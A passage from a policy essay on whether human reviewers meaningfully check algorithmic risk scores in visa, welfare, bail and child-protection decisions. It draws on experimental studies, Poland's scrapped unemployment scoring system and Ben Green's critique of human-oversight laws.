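Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulations could set a demanding standard, such as a minimum time for each file, or declare that a brief check is enough. The Home Office would benefit from the weaker standard, so Parliament would need to examine such regulations closely.

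### How people respond to algorithmic advice

All these laws assume that a human reviewer will correct at least some of the software's mistakes. Experiments give a mixed picture.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the assumption with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

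The participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A visa officer may have different priorities, but could also put their employer's targets before the applicant.

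These results suggest that repairing the software would help more than adding a reviewer, but they don't show that people trust computers blindly. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, even when other information gave them reason to doubt the advice.

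The second experiment found a different problem, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from a person or a program. If visa officers behaved this way, they would accept a false warning about an applicant from a distrusted country but question the same warning about someone else. Their decisions would then be discriminatory even if the software treated both applicants equally.

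The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found no selective adherence. In that scandal, the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show how long such alertness would last.

Officials who do reject the software's advice may make the result worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it, and seemed to make better use of relevant information the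 algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

Average figures would hide those skilled judges. An authority that identified them could send them the difficult cases or teach others their methods. To identify them, it would need to record the result of each override. This is easier for bail than for visas, because nobody can observe whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time.

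### Time, and the cost of disagreeing

Reviewers with little time may rarely overrule a computer, as happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014, a computer used information about unemployed people, including their answers to a questionnaire, to place them in one of three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Jędrzej Niklas's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). Lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective discouraged them from disagreeing.

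Clerks changed 58 of every 10,000 results, so they corrected at most 58 mistakes per 10,000. A rate this low is reassuring only if the software was almost never wrong, and few people would expect that of a questionnaire that sorts the unemployed into three groups. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it.

Longer reviews also cost more. Suppose a visa office must review 10,000 flagged applications and each official works seven hours a day. The work would take one official 48 working days at two minutes a file and 238 at ten minutes. Much of the expected saving from software comes from shorter reviews, so a finance ministry will prefer two minutes, even though that is barely enough time to open the applicant's documents.

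An authority can also discourage officials from rejecting recommendations without forbidding them to do so. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a busy official has a reason to accept. Under ETIAS, for example, an official who approves an application against Europol's advice must record why. Requiring reasons for refusals as well makes the burden more even, provided that officials cannot paste them from a template.

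### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require.

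Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight makes governments more willing to use flawed or controversial algorithms. A minister can answer criticism of a risk score by saying that an official always decides. If the score is wrong, the official who failed to notice can take the blame, although the people who bought and designed the system had more control over the error.

The official defence of ETIAS, that a person will examine every hit, fits this argument, as does IRCC's assurance that only officers can refuse a Canadian visa.

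Green proposes that an agency must first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review this evidence, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. This would be slow, and many agencies would struggle to produce good evidence for a new system. But they could begin with a limited trial, as IRCC did for visitors from China and India.

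Defenders of human review reply that it can work if reviewers have enough time, their own information and the power to change the result. Evidence from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports them. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a period, the system displayed some miscalculated scores without the workers' knowledge.

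De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had spoken to callers and could consult other records, so they could check the score against other information. The study covers only one office with experienced staff, who still missed some errors, but it examines real decisions and real mistakes.

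An ETIAS official looking at a risk indicator would usually be worse placed to correct an error, since she may know little beyond the facts that triggered it. An appeal should work better because the applicant can supply new evidence, but the applicant needs a useful explanation to know what to send. Without one, an applicant might send bank statements when the official was worried about an old overstay.

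The reply to Green therefore justifies human review only where those conditions exist, and an authority can test whether they do. It could give false risk scores to 200 old applications with known correct outcomes and mix them into the reviewers' normal work, without affecting any real applicant. If reviewers noticed 30 of the false scores, they would be catching 15% of the errors. The authority could then test whether more time or better information improved that figure. If neither did, it would have to repair the software or stop using it, because the reviewers would provide little protection.
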